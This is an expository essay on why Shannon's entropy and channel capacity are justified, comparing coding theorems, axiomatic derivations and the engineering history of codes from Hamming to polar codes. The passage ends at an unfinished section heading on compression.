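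The capacity is the largest possible entropy of the output minus the entropy of the noise. The output is seven binary digits, so its entropy is at most 7 bits, and the noise has eight equally likely cases, which gives it an entropy of 3 bits. The capacity is therefore 4 bits per block, or 4/7 of a bit per digit.

Richard Hamming's method gives a code with this rate. The digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the message, and the encoder chooses the other three as follows:

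- Position 4 makes the sum of positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 even.
- Position 2 makes the sum of positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 even.
- Position 1 makes the sum of positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even.

The receiver computes the same three sums, writes 0 for each even sum and 1 for each odd sum, and reads the results in this order as a binary number. That number is the position of the wrong digit, or zero if no digit is wrong.

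To send 1011, for instance, the encoder puts 1, 0, 1 and 1 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the rules complete the block as 0110011. If noise changes the sixth digit, the receiver gets 0110001. The first two sums are now odd and the third is even, which gives 110, binary for 6. The receiver changes the sixth digit back and recovers the message.

The code corrects every error that this channel can make, so its error probability is zero. Each of its 16 codewords can arrive in eight different forms, and together these make up all 128 sequences of seven binary digits, so there is no room for another codeword.

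Shannon called the example somewhat unrealistic, because real noise can cause more than one error per block. On the memoryless channel that flips 11% of bits, the code fails about 17.5% of the time because two or more of the seven digits are wrong. Its rate of 0.571 is above that channel's capacity of 0.5, so no code with the same rate could be reliable on it.

Capacity depends on the pattern of errors as well as their rate. In Shannon's example, each digit is wrong one time in eight. A memoryless channel with the same error rate has a capacity of only 0.456, because the receiver can no longer assume that a block contains at most one error.

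The best way to use a channel is sometimes hard to guess. Shannon considered a channel with three symbols, where noise never affects the first but may turn the second and third into each other. If each of those two is changed with probability 0.11, the formula gives a capacity of about 1.27 bits per use. To reach it, the sender should use the first symbol about 41% of the time and each of the others about 29%. Using all three equally often would give about 1.25 bits. If the noise makes the second and third symbols indistinguishable, the capacity drops to 1 bit, since they then act as a single symbol.

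### One unit for sources and channels

Shannon stated his theorem for a source and a channel together. If the source's entropy per second is below the channel's capacity per second, some system can transmit the source's messages with as few errors as desired. No system can do this if the entropy is above the capacity.

The first part follows from the two coding theorems. One encoder compresses the messages to slightly more than H digits per symbol, and a second protects those digits with a channel code whose rate is slightly below C. Designing the first encoder requires knowing only about the source, and designing the second requires knowing only about the channel. The converse also applies to combined designs, in which the channel code uses the source's patterns, because Fano's inequality and the data-processing inequality don't depend on how many stages the encoder has. For long blocks,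 separate design therefore does as well as combined design, a result information theorists call the separation of source and channel coding.

A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, and the flipping channel has a capacity of 0.5 bits per use, so it should be possible to send one toss per use. Sending the tosses directly, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, gets 11% of them wrong. A receiver who ignores the channel and always guesses tails gets only 10% wrong. With coding, the same channel can deliver the tosses almost perfectly. An encoder can compress 100,000 tosses to 48,000 digits and send those with a code of rate 0.48, which takes 100,000 uses of the channel. The best codes of this kind fail in fewer than one block in 1,000.

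Shannon noted that if a source produces H bits per second and the channel's capacity C is smaller, the sender can transmit C bits per second and ignore the rest. This leaves an equivocation of about H − C, and no method can leave less than H − C.

Source and channel coding can be designed separately, but they don't have to be. Shannon observed that telegraph operators could have saved about half the time by compressing English, but they left most of its redundancy in place, so a reader could work out a sizable fraction of wrong letters from context. He thought this was probably not a bad approximation to ideal coding in many cases. Noise is a second reason ideal coding involves long delays, because the receiver has to see a large sample of noise before deciding what the sender transmitted. The argument for separate design is weaker when users cannot wait.

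Because entropy and capacity use the same unit, an engineer can compare any source with any channel. johnswentworth (2023) discusses this in "Shannon's Surprising Discovery", a LessWrong post in the unfinished series *From Atoms To Agents*. According to the post, engineers in the early twentieth century would have expected telephone calls and telegrams to need different kinds of line. The surprise was that capacity is fungible, like money or energy. Anyone with a channel can use its capacity to send speech, text or anything else, given a suitable encoder and decoder. johnswentworth applies this to the study of agency, arguing that designed or evolved systems should use capacity efficiently wherever it is scarce, whether between the departments of a company or between the cells of an organism.

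The theorems support the claim that capacity is fungible, at least for users who can wait for long blocks. The consequence for companies and organisms follows only if competition or selection has removed most of the waste, and if the gains from better coding are worth the delay and the resources the machinery uses. The coding theorems don't account for that delay or those resources.

### The standard that the two theorems set

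The following standard for what a theorem must do to justify a definition is reconstructed from what the compression theorem and the noisy-channel theorem have in common. Shannon did not state one himself.

Both coding theorems begin with a task that people can describe without mentioning entropy or capacity, such as storing a message in few digits or sending it fast with hardly any errors. Shannon's short converse shows why this matters. As long as it is stated only in terms of equivocation, it can convince only people who already accept the formula.

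The second requirement is achievability. If repetition were the best possible method, the capacity formula would still give a correct upper limit, but no method could approach it.

A converse is also necessary, because without one the formula might describe only the methods known so far. The Hamming code corrects every error on its channel at a rate of 4/7, which shows that the channel's capacity is at least 4/7. The capacity is exactly 4/7 because no code can transmit reliably at a higher rate.

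Finally, the same measure has to give the limit for many sources and channels. The expression "1 minus the entropy of the flips" gives the right limit for every channel that flips bits independently, but not for the three-symbol channel. The maximum of the mutual information gives the limit for every memoryless channel, for any error tolerance strictly between 0 and 1. This requirement is a matter of degree, since even entropy fails to give a single limit for the source that picks one of two coins at the start and tosses only that one. Anyone who applies the standard to a new measure therefore has to decide how wide a range of cases is enough.

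## The case for axioms: entropy as the only formula that fits

On the axiomatic view, the entropy formula follows from what people mean by uncertainty, so it applies wherever there are probabilities and does not depend on the needs of telephone engineers. For example, a doctor who hesitates between three diagnoses is uncertain, but she has no message to compress and no channel to send it over. If entropy measures her uncertainty, it can hardly be because entropy gives the length of an ideal code for the diagnoses of ten thousand patients.

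The physicist Edwin Jaynes expected that deductions from any measure other than entropy, "if carried far enough, will eventually lead to contradiction", a remark that Brukner and Zeilinger quote in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Measurements*. In *Lectures on Entropy. Part I*, Jakšić (2018) set out to show that a few natural requirements determine the formula for entropy up to the choice of unit.

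### Shannon's three conditions

Shannon required three properties of a measure H of the uncertainty about which of several events will occur:

- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in H.
- Growth: if all the options are equally likely, H increases with their number.
- Staging: if we split a choice into two successive choices, the original H is the H of the first choice plus the H of the second, weighted by the probability that we have to make the second.

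Shannon illustrated staging with three options that have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Suppose these are the doctor's three diagnoses. She can find the right one in a single step, or she can first test whether it is the most likely one. Half the time it is not, and she then has to choose between the other two, which now have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The end result is the same, so the condition requires

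H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + 1/2 × H(2/3, 1/3).

The entropy formula gives 0.5 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 bits on the left and 1 + 1/2 × 0.918 = 1.459 bits on the right.

The probability of a wrong guess, the rival to entropy introduced earlier, fails the same check. Her best single guess is wrong half the time, so the left side is 1/2, but the right side is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 2/3. Staging is the only requirement this rival fails. It is continuous, and it grows with the number of equal options, since a guess among n of them is wrong with probability 1 − 1/n.

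### From the conditions to the formula

Let A(n) be the uncertainty of a choice among n equally likely options. We can choose among eight options by choosing three times between two halves, so staging gives A(8) = 3A(2). In the same way, for any whole numbers s and m,

A(s^m) = m × A(s).

Logarithms have this property, but so do other functions, such as the number of prime factors of n, counting repeats. That function violates the growth requirement, however, because it is 3 for eight options and only 2 for nine.

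With growth added, we can compare a choice among three options with a choice between two. The number 3^10 is 59,049, which lies between 2^15 and 2^16. So 10A(3) lies between 15A(2) and 16A(2), and the ratio of A(3) to A(2) is between 1.5 and 1.6. Using 3^100 instead, which lies between 2^158 and 2^159, narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59. Shannon's proof does this for any s and t. For every n there is an m such that s^m ≤ t^n < s^(m+1), and growth then gives

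m/n ≤ A(t)/A(s) ≤ (m+1)/n.

Taking logarithms of the first inequality shows that log t / log s lies between the same two limits. The limits are 1/n apart, and n can be as large as we like, so the two ratios are equal. Hence A(n) = K log n for some positive constant K.

Unequal probabilities need one more use of staging. Put three red balls, two white balls and one blue ball in a bag and draw one. This is a choice among six equally likely balls, with uncertainty K log 6. It is also a choice of colour, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, followed by a choice among the balls of that colour. Therefore

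K log 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + K × (1/2 log 3 + 1/3 log 2 + 1/6 log 1).

In bits, H is 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459, as before. If there are N balls in all and n of them have a given colour, that colour has probability p = n/N, and the same argument gives

H = K Σ p (log N − log n) = K Σ p log(1/p).

This argument covers all rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to the rest. If we set the uncertainty of a fair coin to 1 bit, K is 1 and the logarithm has base 2. The proof doesn't use codes, digits or long blocks.

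### Other conditions that lead to entropy

Later mathematicians reached the same formula from different or weaker conditions. Shalizi's *Information Theory, Axiomatic Foundations, Connections to Statistics* (2008), a note for a data-mining course, lists four axioms from Aleksandr Khinchin. Uncertainty must depend only on the events' probabilities, not their labels. It must be greatest when all options are equally likely, and adding an impossible option must not change it. The fourth axiom is a form of staging, in which the uncertainty about X and Y together equals the uncertainty about X plus the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

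Dmitry Faddeev dropped the growth condition. In his version, as Csiszár describes it, it is enough that staging holds when we split one option into two, that H doesn't depend on the order of three probabilities, and that H is continuous for two outcomes. Others weakened the continuity condition until it was enough for H to be bounded.

Jakšić gives a modern proof that uses continuity instead of assuming that A(n) grows with n. To choose among n equal options, we can first ask whether the answer is one particular option and, if it is not, choose among the other n − 1. For large n, the answer to the first question is almost certainly no, so by continuity it carries almost no uncertainty. Jakšić deduces that A(n) − A(n−1) shrinks to zero as n grows. This excludes the number of prime factors of n, which keeps jumping up and down.

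János Aczél, Bruno Forte and Che Tat Ng used no rule about choices made in stages. They required that relabelling the outcomes or adding an impossible one change nothing, that the uncertainties of two independent variables add up, and that the joint uncertainty of any two variables be no greater than the sum. Only two measures, and sums of them, meet these conditions: entropy and the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. The logarithm is 1 bit for any coin that can land both ways, however biased, but drops to zero when one side becomes impossible, so requiring continuity for two outcomes leaves only entropy. Csiszár calls this the "intuitively most appealing" axiomatic result. It is probably the best one for a defender of axioms to use, because it doesn't depend on first accepting an averaging rule.

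Csiszár also reports a result about a forecaster who announces probabilities for three or more outcomes and receives a penalty that depends only on q, the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. Honest forecasts always give the lowest expected penalty only if the penalty is log(1/q), up to a choice of unit and an added constant. An honest forecaster's average penalty is then the entropy. Several arguments therefore lead to the same formula, and some of them start far from communication.

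### How much depends on the staging condition

Staging is a much stronger demand than it looks. A weaker and perhaps more natural one is that the uncertainties of independent events add up, so that two tosses of a coin are twice as uncertain as one. If we replace Khinchin's last axiom with this, every member of a family that Alfréd Rényi introduced satisfies the list:

H_α = (1/(1−α)) × log₂ Σ p^α,

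where α is any non-negative number. Setting α to 1 makes the formula 0/0, but as α approaches 1 its value approaches the entropy.

All the Rényi entropies give 1 bit for a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads one time in ten they disagree:

| α | Rényi entropy of the biased coin, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 1/2 | 0.678 |
| 1 (Shannon's entropy) | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.286 |
| very large | approaches 0.152 |

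With α = 2, the uncertainty about the doctor's three diagnoses is 1.363 bits when calculated in one step and 1.424 bits when calculated in two. Someone who is not bothered by this discrepancy has no reason so far to prefer 0.469 to 0.286.

We can also keep staging but change its weights. Jan Havrda and František Charvát weighted the second choice by p^α instead of p. For α = 2 and a suitable unit, the result is 1 − Σ p², the probability that two independent draws differ. The doctor's diagnoses give 0.611 in one step and 1/2 + 1/4 × 4/9, again 0.611, in two. This measure also has a uniqueness theorem, which Csiszár notes needs no continuity or similar assumption. Entropy is therefore not the only measure that can be proved to be the only formula fitting its axioms.

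The conditions of Aczél, Forte and Ng exclude both the Rényi entropies and the Havrda–Charvát measures. According to Csiszár, the Rényi entropies allow the joint uncertainty of two variables to exceed the sum of their separate uncertainties, except when α is 0 or 1, and the Havrda–Charvát measures are not additive for independent events. The case for Shannon entropy therefore depends on requiring additivity, and Shalizi doubts that this requirement is enough to support it. He doesn't see what error he would be making if he claimed to be only five times as uncertain about thirty-two coin tosses as about one, rather than exactly thirty-two times.

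Shalizi also asks whether all uncertainty belongs on a single scale, since not knowing which of two places a mile apart holds his pen seems different from not knowing which side of the Atlantic his keys are on. He finds Khinchin's last axiom less reasonable than the others. One could add the largest remaining uncertainty about Y instead of the average, and the uncertainties of independent events would still add. He concludes that axioms replace the question of why we should use a formula with the question of why we should accept these axioms and not others. Axioms do make clear exactly what a theory assumes, and they show that it holds in any system that satisfies them, but he thinks their value comes from what they let us prove. Khinchin's last axiom is less natural than a weaker rule that covers only independent events, but he prefers it because it leads to a much more fruitful theory,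 with closer links to coding and statistics.

Csiszár, who works in the field, reaches a similar conclusion in his survey. He knows of one case in which axioms led to a new measure of practical interest, Havrda and Charvát's. He adds that Rényi's axiomatic work started research that later found uses for a measure nobody had cared about. He also credits axioms with proofs that no measure has certain desirable combinations of properties. He says the other main results of the previous thirty years mostly interest specialists in functional equations.

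### Do the axioms fail for quantum measurements?

If the axioms are what justifies entropy, entropy should lose that justification wherever they fail. Brukner and Zeilinger argued in 2001 that they fail in quantum mechanics. They read staging as the rule that the information from experiment A followed by experiment B equals the information from A plus the average information from B once the result of A is known. This rule requires probabilities for the joint results of A and B. For some pairs of quantum measurements no such probabilities exist, because the system cannot have definite values for both at once.

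Their main example uses polarized light. Photons that have passed a vertical filter never pass a horizontal one, so the result at the horizontal filter is certain. If we insert a filter at 45 degrees between the two, a quarter of the photons that passed the vertical filter also pass the horizontal one. The extra measurement has made the result at the horizontal filter uncertain. This seems to contradict Shannon's result that learning one thing never increases the average uncertainty about another.

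Brukner and Zeilinger proposed a different measure, the sum of (p − 1/n)² over the n outcomes. They wanted the total over a full set of complementary measurements to stay the same for an isolated system. For a particle's spin, these are measurements along three perpendicular axes. The three entropies add up to 2 bits if the spin points along one axis and about 2.2 bits if it points midway between two, but the total of Brukner and Zeilinger's measure is 1/2 in both cases.

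Timpson (2002), in *On a Supposed Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shannon Information in Quantum Mechanics*, replied that they had misread the axiom. The axiom concerns two descriptions of a single experiment, such as drawing one ball and noting first its colour and then which ball it is. An experimenter can group the outcomes of a quantum measurement in the same way, and all the probabilities exist. The photon example compares two different arrangements of filters, so it does not give a single joint distribution that could violate Shannon's inequality. Timpson also saw no reason why a measure of information should add up to a constant over complementary measurements.

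Timpson also replied that even if the axiom did fail, only the proof of uniqueness would fail with it, and entropy could still measure uncertainty. Jos Uffink had derived a whole class of uncertainty measures, including entropy, without using staging. Timpson bases the meaning of H partly on the compression theorem and partly on how much we expect to learn from an outcome. Brukner and Zeilinger had objected to the related idea of counting yes-or-no questions, because a quantum system holds no sequence of answers before anyone measures it. Timpson answered that the number of typical sequences depends only on the probabilities, so recording the results takes the same number of digits whether or not they existed before measurement.

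Timpson's reply on the axiom is convincing, but his two grounds for H are not equally strong. He allows that other functions could also measure what we expect to learn, as long as they increase with the number of typical sequences. He also notes, following Uffink, that the most significant consequences Shannon drew, apart from the compression theorem, hold for Uffink's whole class of measures. So without the staging axiom, the case for the logarithm rests on coding.

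### When axioms come first: partial information decomposition

Entropy had both axioms and coding theorems from the beginning, so it is hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. Partial information decomposition is a better test because it began with axioms. It aims to split the information that several sources give about a target into parts. If two thermometers both show that a room is hot, that information is shared. Information that only one source gives is unique to that source. Some information is available only from a combination of sources. For example, if the target is whether two fair coin tosses differ, either result alone gives no information about it, but the two together determine it, which gives 1 bit of combined information.

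For sources S₁ and S₂ and a target T, the parts should satisfy

I(S₁;T) = shared + unique to S₁,

I(S₂;T) = shared + unique to S₂,

I(S₁,S₂;T) = shared + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + combined.

Shannon's theory supplies the three quantities on the left, but the right has four unknowns, so one more definition is needed. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed axioms for the shared part. The order of the sources must not matter, and adding a source must never increase the information they all share. With only one source, the shared information must equal that source's mutual information with the target, a condition known as self-redundancy.

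Many measures satisfy these axioms. Williams and Beer's own measure is the average, over the target's possible outcomes, of the smallest amount of information that any source reveals about that outcome. If the target is a record of two independent fair coins, and each coin is a source, then each source reveals 1 bit about every outcome, so the measure gives 1 bit of shared information. Critics objected that the coins share no information, because they reveal the same amount about different things. Some added an axiom to exclude this result and others started from a new idea of sharing, which led to many rival measures, each with properties that its inventors found intuitive.

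In 2014, Nils Bertschinger and co-authors instead based unique information on decisions whose reward depends on the target. S₁ has unique information only if there is some decision in which a person who sees S₁ can do better than one who sees S₂. With the two coins, someone betting on the first coin gains from seeing it but not from seeing the second. Their measure therefore gives each coin 1 unique bit and finds no shared information, while Williams and Beer's gives neither coin any unique information. The unique information in S₁ is the smallest amount that S₁ adds once S₂ is known, across all joint distributions that preserve each source's own relationship with the target.

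The decision argument comes closer to what the coding theorems provide, because it starts from a task that people can describe without the measure. It is still weaker, because by itself it establishes when unique information should be zero but not how many bits there should be otherwise.

Williams and Beer arranged all the parts in a lattice, a diagram that orders the ways sources and groups of sources can share information, and required the parts to add up to the total. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no decomposition of this kind works for every system of three sources, so for three or more sources the difficulty is worse than having too many candidates. The proof constructs two systems with identical parts but different totals, so no rule for adding up the parts could give the right total for both.

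*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces the problem to double counting. If a third variable records whether the two coins differ, the three variables together have an entropy of 2 bits. But each variable is unpredictable from either of the others alone and fully predictable from both, which gives one combined bit for each, or three in total. The paper concludes that the requirement that the parts add up must be relaxed or changed. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further conflicts, using a definition of shared information that keeps self-redundancy but allows an added source to increase what is shared. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also begins from an inconsistency with three sources.

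The axioms for entropy are consistent and have exactly one solution, so none of this counts against them. But it shows that plausible axioms can have many solutions or none, and that we cannot tell which from their plausibility. The impossibility proofs are also a success for the axiomatic method, of the kind Csiszár had in mind, because nobody could have found the conflict without first stating the requirements precisely.

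### Coding theorems also assume a task

A defender of axioms can answer that coding theorems also depend on choices. They assume that the task is to reproduce messages almost without error, that every digit takes the same resources to send, and that long delays are acceptable. A doctor who uses entropy to measure uncertainty about a diagnosis need not accept any of these assumptions.

Shannon's treatment of continuous signals supports the point. No finite number of digits can reproduce a voltage exactly, so the designer must choose how to measure the quality of the copy. Shannon defined the source's rate as the smallest mutual information between original and copy that achieves the required quality. For white noise with average power Q and an allowed mean square error N, the rate is log₂(Q/N) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. That is 6.64 bits if the allowed error is 1% of the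 power and 3.32 if it is 10%. A different criterion, such as how many words a listener misunderstands, would give other figures. Shannon added that the theory of discrete messages also tacitly assumes a criterion, the frequency of errors.

Coding theorems and axioms both depend on choices, but of different kinds. A coding task specifies what someone wants done and leaves the resulting number open. Before the proof, nobody could be sure that the compression limit would be an average of logarithms. The staging axiom is already a rule about how the number must behave, and it has the averaging built in. Shannon justified the rate for continuous signals with a coding theorem, not with axioms.

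The difference narrows when the axioms describe what a person should do. Csiszár surveys conditions on rules for revising a prior guess after learning some constraints on the true distribution. One condition is that a person who learns only the total probability of two outcomes should keep the ratio between their probabilities. Together with three others, it implies that the person should choose the distribution that meets the constraints and has the smallest relative entropy to the prior guess. Csiszár considers such results more relevant than axioms for the measures themselves, because they directly concern how people use the measures. They may also suit the doctor better than a theorem about codewords.

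### Which came first

The 1948 paper contains no account of how Shannon first reached the formula. It presents the axioms before the coding theorems, and some readers have taken this as the order in which he found them. Ralph Hartley, whose work Shannon cited, had already used the logarithm in 1928 as a measure of information for equally likely options.

In his introduction, which Jakšić quotes, Shannon gives three reasons for choosing a logarithm. It is practical, because adding one relay to a group doubles the number of possible states and adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number. It simplifies the mathematics. And it fits intuition, since two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. The remark about punched cards is both a condition on the measure and a claim about storage, so we can't tell from it whether Shannon was thinking of axioms or of codes when he extended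 the logarithm to unequal probabilities.

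## The case for use: working codes and the acceptance of the theory

Engineers were using entropy and capacity before most mathematicians took Shannon's proofs seriously, and more than forty years before anyone built a practical code that came close to the capacity of an ordinary noisy channel. Perhaps, then, people accepted the formulas because they were useful. The engineers and historians cited below don't put the argument this way, but much of what they report supports it.

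Mathematicians were at first unenthusiastic about Shannon's theory. The probability theorist Joseph Doob reviewed the 1948 paper and wrote that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". *The Early Days of Information Theory* (Pierce 1973) dates the first steps towards proofs that satisfied mathematicians to 1953. Pierce was an engineer at Bell Laboratories who often saw Shannon while he was working out the theory. Varshney (2004), in *Engineering Theory and Mathematics in the Early Development of Information Theory*, finds that mathematicians did not pursue the subject until the mid-1950s. American radio engineers founded a professional group for it in 1951 and gave it three sessions at their 1952 convention. If the theory's authority had come from checked proofs, we would expect mathematicians, who were best able to check them, to have taken it up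 before engineers did.

Engineers can believe a theorem and act on it without a proof that would satisfy Doob, so it matters how they used the formulas for entropy and channel capacity.

### What engineers did with the theory

According to Varshney, some researchers used the theory to evaluate existing systems. Ernest Kretzmer of Bell Laboratories measured the statistics of television pictures in 1952 and estimated how much channel capacity a better code could save. In 1953 Nelson Blachman calculated how much of a channel's capacity a radio system wastes if it varies only the strength of the signal or only its phase. When the noise is very weak, each method can use half of the capacity. Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and in 1951 he lowered his estimate of the entropy of English to about 1 bit per character.

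Others treated the limits as an ideal to work towards. David Huffman devised his optimal code for a project in Robert Fano's class at MIT, because the methods of Shannon and Fano approached the optimum only as blocks grew longer. In the mid-1950s Kretzmer and two colleagues designed a fairly simple code that sent drawings by facsimile at about 12% of the usual rate.

Jerome Wiesner, who directed MIT's electronics laboratory, said in 1953 that communication engineers had been like petroleum engineers without a unit such as the gallon. His remark is probably the best contemporary evidence for the argument from use, since he praised the theory for giving engineers a measure and did not mention proofs. But a gallon is useful because the volume of the oil determines the size of the tank. Bits are useful in the same way only if the entropy of a source determines the channel capacity it needs, which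 the coding theorems established. Kretzmer's estimate would have meant little without those theorems.

Many engineers also found the theory impractical. John Costas of General Electric warned in 1952 that complex equipment would limit the use of elaborate codes. Two Bell engineers found that the theory offered nothing useful for messages of about ten digits. Shannon himself called one of his ideas for telephone exchanges too complicated to be practical. Edgar Gilbert, also at Bell, objected that a code with a low average error probability could still have a high one for particular telephone numbers. A designer can avoid this by discarding the worst codewords, as described earlier. In 1957 the mathematician Jacob Wolfowitz proved a version of the theorem that holds for every codeword.

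### Did one digital format cause the excitement?

There is some evidence that engineers were excited chiefly because a single digital format could now serve telephone calls, telegrams and television. Shannon opened his 1948 paper by mentioning new methods of modulation, including pulse-code modulation (PCM), which turns a voice into a stream of binary digits. *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of Soni and Goodman's biography of Shannon, reports that two papers on the advantages of PCM appeared within a month of the second half of Shannon's 1948 paper.

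Those papers are weak evidence of how engineers in general reacted. Shannon co-wrote one paper from that month, "The Philosophy of PCM", with Pierce and Barney Oliver, a close friend. According to Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*, Oliver had heard the theory before its publication and called himself its "mid-wife".

PCM was also exciting before 1948. Its inventor, Alec Reeves, had patented it in France in 1939, and a military system that used it was publicly demonstrated in October 1945. Pierce singles out its resistance to noise as the attraction. Doubling the bandwidth of a PCM system doubles the signal-to-noise ratio of the recovered message, measured in decibels, whereas with FM radio the ratio rises much more slowly. Some of Pierce's colleagues tried and failed to get PCM into the Bell telephone company's first long-distance microwave system. He remembers believing that PCM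 was the future and, mistakenly, that the future had arrived.

Pierce also lists engineers' main reactions to the theory. They tried to squeeze signals into narrower bands, measure the rates of sources, evaluate existing systems, find better modulation and devise error-correcting codes. The list does not include a common format. Pierce's account is not conclusive, because he was writing 25 years later and had been part of Shannon's circle. But the evidence supports only the weaker claim that engineers valued a common unit. The idea that channel capacity works like a currency better explains why that unit is useful than how engineers reacted to the theory in 1948.

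### The bandwagon

The theory soon spread far beyond engineering. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation wrote an explanation for general readers, and the University of Illinois published it with Shannon's paper as a book in 1949. The book sold 6,000 copies in four years. Weaver hoped that the theory would also help explain meaning and how messages affect conduct. *A Bibliography on Information Theory* (Stumpers, 1955) lists papers on experimental psychology and air traffic control. One researcher estimated the capacity of the ear at 50,000 bits per second and the eye at 4.3 million. Pierce thought these figures unreasonably high.

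In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) responded that the theory had "certainly been sold, if not oversold". He listed biology, psychology, linguistics, physics, economics and the theory of organization among the fields borrowing it. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in such fields and thought some results promising. But he warned that its basic results "are aimed in a very specific direction", which might not be relevant to psychology or economics. Applying them there would take hypotheses and experiments, not just "translating words to a new domain". For example, only experiments can show whether a person sometimes acts like an ideal decoder.

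By 1956 entropy was popular in many fields, but Shannon did not accept its popularity as evidence that it belonged there. Pierce, more harshly, calls most of the papers on information theory published through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work. These criticisms are a problem for the argument that wide adoption is enough to justify a definition. The argument would be stronger if it counted only uses that could have failed, such as a code designed to transmit drawings at a lower rate.

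It can be hard to say what the theory contributed. Varshney calls colour television its most conspicuous practical success. Pierce instead attributes the savings in colour television to the human eye, which is slow and resolves little detail in colour. In his view, engineers devised such schemes through their own ingenuity, and information theory gave them a way of looking at the schemes.

### "Coding is dead"

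Error-correcting codes are the clearest test of the theory, because Shannon had shown that reliable transmission is possible at rates up to capacity but had not supplied a practical method. For two decades most researchers worked on algebraic codes, such as the early Hamming code, which are designed to maximize the smallest number of positions in which any two codewords differ. This guarantees that the receiver can correct a certain number of errors, but the approach did not produce codes that reached capacity.

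Another approach made each codeword a path through a branching tree. The receiver follows the path that seems most likely and goes back when it stops fitting the received signal. NASA used this method, called sequential decoding, for a spacecraft launched in 1968. But above a rate called the cutoff rate, the average amount of searching becomes unmanageable. For a channel that flips 11% of bits, the formula in *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (Arıkan, 2015) gives a cutoff rate of about 0.30 bits per use, well below the capacity of 0.5.

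At a workshop for communication engineers in Florida in April 1971, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave what became known as the "coding is dead" talk. He argued that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group cut off from reality, and illustrated this with a slide of rats in a pen. No written record of the meeting seems to survive, so the story depends on participants' memories. Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, suggest that Weldon was really announcing the end of algebraic coding, or at least of large gains from it. They also recount that Irwin Jacobs stood up in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and declared it the future of coding.

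### How codes reached the limit

Engineers usually measure a code's distance from capacity by how much more power it needs than the theoretical minimum. For a signal of power P in a band W hertz wide, with random noise of power N, the capacity is W log₂(1 + P/N) bits per second. Sending 1 bit per second per hertz therefore requires a signal at least as strong as the noise. A code that needs twice the minimum power is 3 decibels (dB) from the limit. Costello and Forney give the following distances, and the last column converts them into power.

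| Scheme | Distance from the limit | Power needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 |
| NASA's standard code, 1970s | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.5 dB | 1.12 |
| Low-density code, simulated, 2001 | 0.040 dB | 1.009 |
| Low-density code, calculated for unlimited block length, 2001 | 0.0045 dB | 1.001 |

(For the last three, the limit is the one for signals with only two levels. The figures allow about one wrong bit in 100,000, except for the low-density codes, where the simulation allowed one in a million and the calculation assumes none.)

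Deep-space missions were the first to adopt the strongest codes, because their ground receivers could be complicated and a gain of a fraction of a decibel was worth a great deal of money.

Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva in 1993. The transmitter sends the message along with two sets of check digits. One simple encoder computes the first set from the message, and another computes the second from the same message in a scrambled order. The receiver has a decoder for each set. The first decoder estimates how likely each message bit is to be 0 or 1 and passes only the new information to the second. The second does the same in return, and they repeat this until the estimates settle. Many listeners assumed the inventors had made a 3 dB error, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

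Robert Gallager had developed a comparable method by 1962. In his low-density parity-check codes, each check covers only a few bits, and the decoder passes probabilities back and forth between bits and checks. Researchers largely forgot his work for more than thirty years. Costello and Forney attribute the neglect in the 1960s and 1970s to the codes being too complex for the available hardware, but find it harder to explain after that. Once turbo codes had shown what was possible, David MacKay and Daniel Spielman independently rediscovered such codes. Later designers let some bits take part in many more checks than others, which led to the 2001 results.

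The coding theorem, as well as better chips, contributed to these successes. Shannon's proof used random codebooks, and in 1955 Peter Elias showed that codes with considerable structure perform as well on average as completely random ones. His student Gallager looked for codes that resembled random ones but could still be decoded. Berrou came from circuit design and was thinking about feedback in amplifiers, but he and Glavieux were inspired by the work of Gérard Battail, who had long urged coding theorists to look for random-like codes.

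### Polar codes

In 2009 Arıkan published polar codes, which reach capacity by an explicit construction. Suppose a channel erases each bit with probability 1/2, so that its capacity is 1/2. To send bits a and b, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if not) and then b. The receiver decodes a first, which requires both transmissions and so fails with probability 3/4. It then decodes b using a, which fails only if both transmissions are lost, with probability 1/4. The two uses of the channel now behave like one worse channel and one better one, with the same total capacity. Repeating the step on pairs of worse channels and pairs of better ones gives failure probabilities of about 94%, 56%, 44% and 6%. After a third round, the worst of the eight channels fails 99.6% of the time and the best 0.4%. As the rounds continue, nearly all the channels become either almost perfect or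 almost useless, and because the total capacity never changes, about half become almost perfect. The sender puts message bits on those and fixed, known bits on the rest, so the rate approaches 1/2. A similar argument works for channels that flip bits.

Arıkan was trying to raise the cutoff rate of sequential decoding. He planned to use the construction inside a larger code, but found that it reached capacity without an outer code. In 2016 the standards body for mobile phones, 3GPP, chose polar codes for the control messages of 5G and low-density codes for users' data. Control messages are short, so a proof about very long blocks was not enough reason to choose polar codes for them. For these messages, designers add extra check digits and have the decoder keep several candidate messages at once.

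### Compression took a different course

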